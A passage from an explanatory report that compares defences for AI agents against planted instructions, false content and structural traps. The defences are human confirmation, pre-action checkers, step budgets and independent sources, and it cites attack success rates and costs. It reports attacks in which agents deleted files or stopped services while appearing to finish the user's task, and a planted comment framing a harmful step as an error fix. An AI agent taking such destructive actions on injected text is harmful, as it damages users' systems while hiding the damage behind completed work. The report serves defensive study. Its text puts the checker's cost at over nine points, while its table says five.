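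Asking a person to confirm irreversible actions is more flexible than forbidding those actions. In SIR's main test, 12 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. Ten of them deleted or changed files or stopped a service, so a rule requiring confirmation for these actions would have interrupted those ten. Checking the finished work would not have been enough to catch the attacks, because the agent also completed the user's task in all 12 cases.

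People can still approve a harmful action. In Xiong and colleagues' sample attacks, the planted comment presents the harmful step as the fix for an error that the agent then encounters. A user who saw only the agent's explanation might well approve it. The noodle order would also look fine unless the confirmation screen showed the platform's own ratings. A useful confirmation request therefore shows the evidence for an action and where that evidence came from.

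Confirmation also takes time. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approvals take more than eight hours a day. If only one refund in 20 is large enough to need approval, they take 25 minutes, but a thief can then avoid approval by keeping each refund below the threshold.

An automatic check is faster. In *EnvTrap*, Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict robot accidents, and each check took about 0.16 seconds. The checks prevented most accidents, but they lowered one robot control model's success rate in safe scenes by more than nine percentage points.

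Much of the reduction in accidents came from training the checker on examples of traps. Under the same limit on computing time, asking a model to reason step by step cut the accident rate by 47.0 percentage points, while the trained checker cut it by 76.3. The trained checker also worked on types of scene that weren't in its training data. These results come from robots, so they don't show how well a similar model would recognise a dangerous refund.

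Liu and colleagues say that the check runs before any irreversible action, but also that blocking the next action is enough. That would be too late if the current action causes the accident. A company that copied the design for payments would have to make the agent wait for the check's result before paying.

### Step budgets and independent sources

A step budget limits how many tool calls an agent can make. It is the simplest protection against circular pages and endless text, but it also stops some legitimate tasks. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a budget of 20 steps in Agent World Model. The median task took six steps, but 13.7% of tasks exceeded the budget. The share of tasks that the agent failed because of the budget is probably lower, since it would have failed some of them anyway.

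The budget also has to leave the agent enough turns to recover. In the AgentLSD challenge where a decoy added 39 turns, a limit of 20 would probably have turned all five of Gemma's successes into failures. That would satisfy a saboteur who only wants the agent to fail, so the shop should pass interrupted tasks to a person rather than close them. It could also watch for repeated visits to the same page, which would catch a simple loop earlier than a fixed limit.

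The most direct protection against false content is to check important facts with an independent source. In Zscaler's tests, every model rejected the fake DeBank site once it had the real one for comparison. The source must be one the attacker can't control. POTEMKIN's fake papers cited one another, so an agent that counted citations as confirmation would have become more confident in a false claim. Before refunding an expensive order, the shop's agent could look up the delivery date in the courier's system instead of relying on a document from the customer.

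Independent checks require extra tool calls, so they are best reserved for facts that determine whether money is transferred. A shop that also sets a tight step limit would have to set aside some steps for verification, or a maze of links could use up the limit before the agent checked anything.

| Protection | Planted instructions | False content | Structural traps | Measured benefit | Measured cost |
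|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sources, as in PIPES | Strong | Strong if the author has no authority over the claim | None | Attack success fell from 84.7% to 2.3% | No loss on normal tasks |
| Limited permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Little | None against attacks | None |
| Checks before risky actions, as in EnvTrap | Possible, but tested only on robots | Possible, but tested only on robots | Strong for rearranged rooms | Accidents fell from 83.4% to about 7% | Five points of success in safe scenes; 0.16 seconds per check |
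| Limit of 20 steps | None | None | Limits wasted effort | None against attacks | Up to 13.7% of ordinary tasks |
| Independent source | Little | Strong if the attacker can't control it | Little | Every model rejected the fake DeBank site | None |
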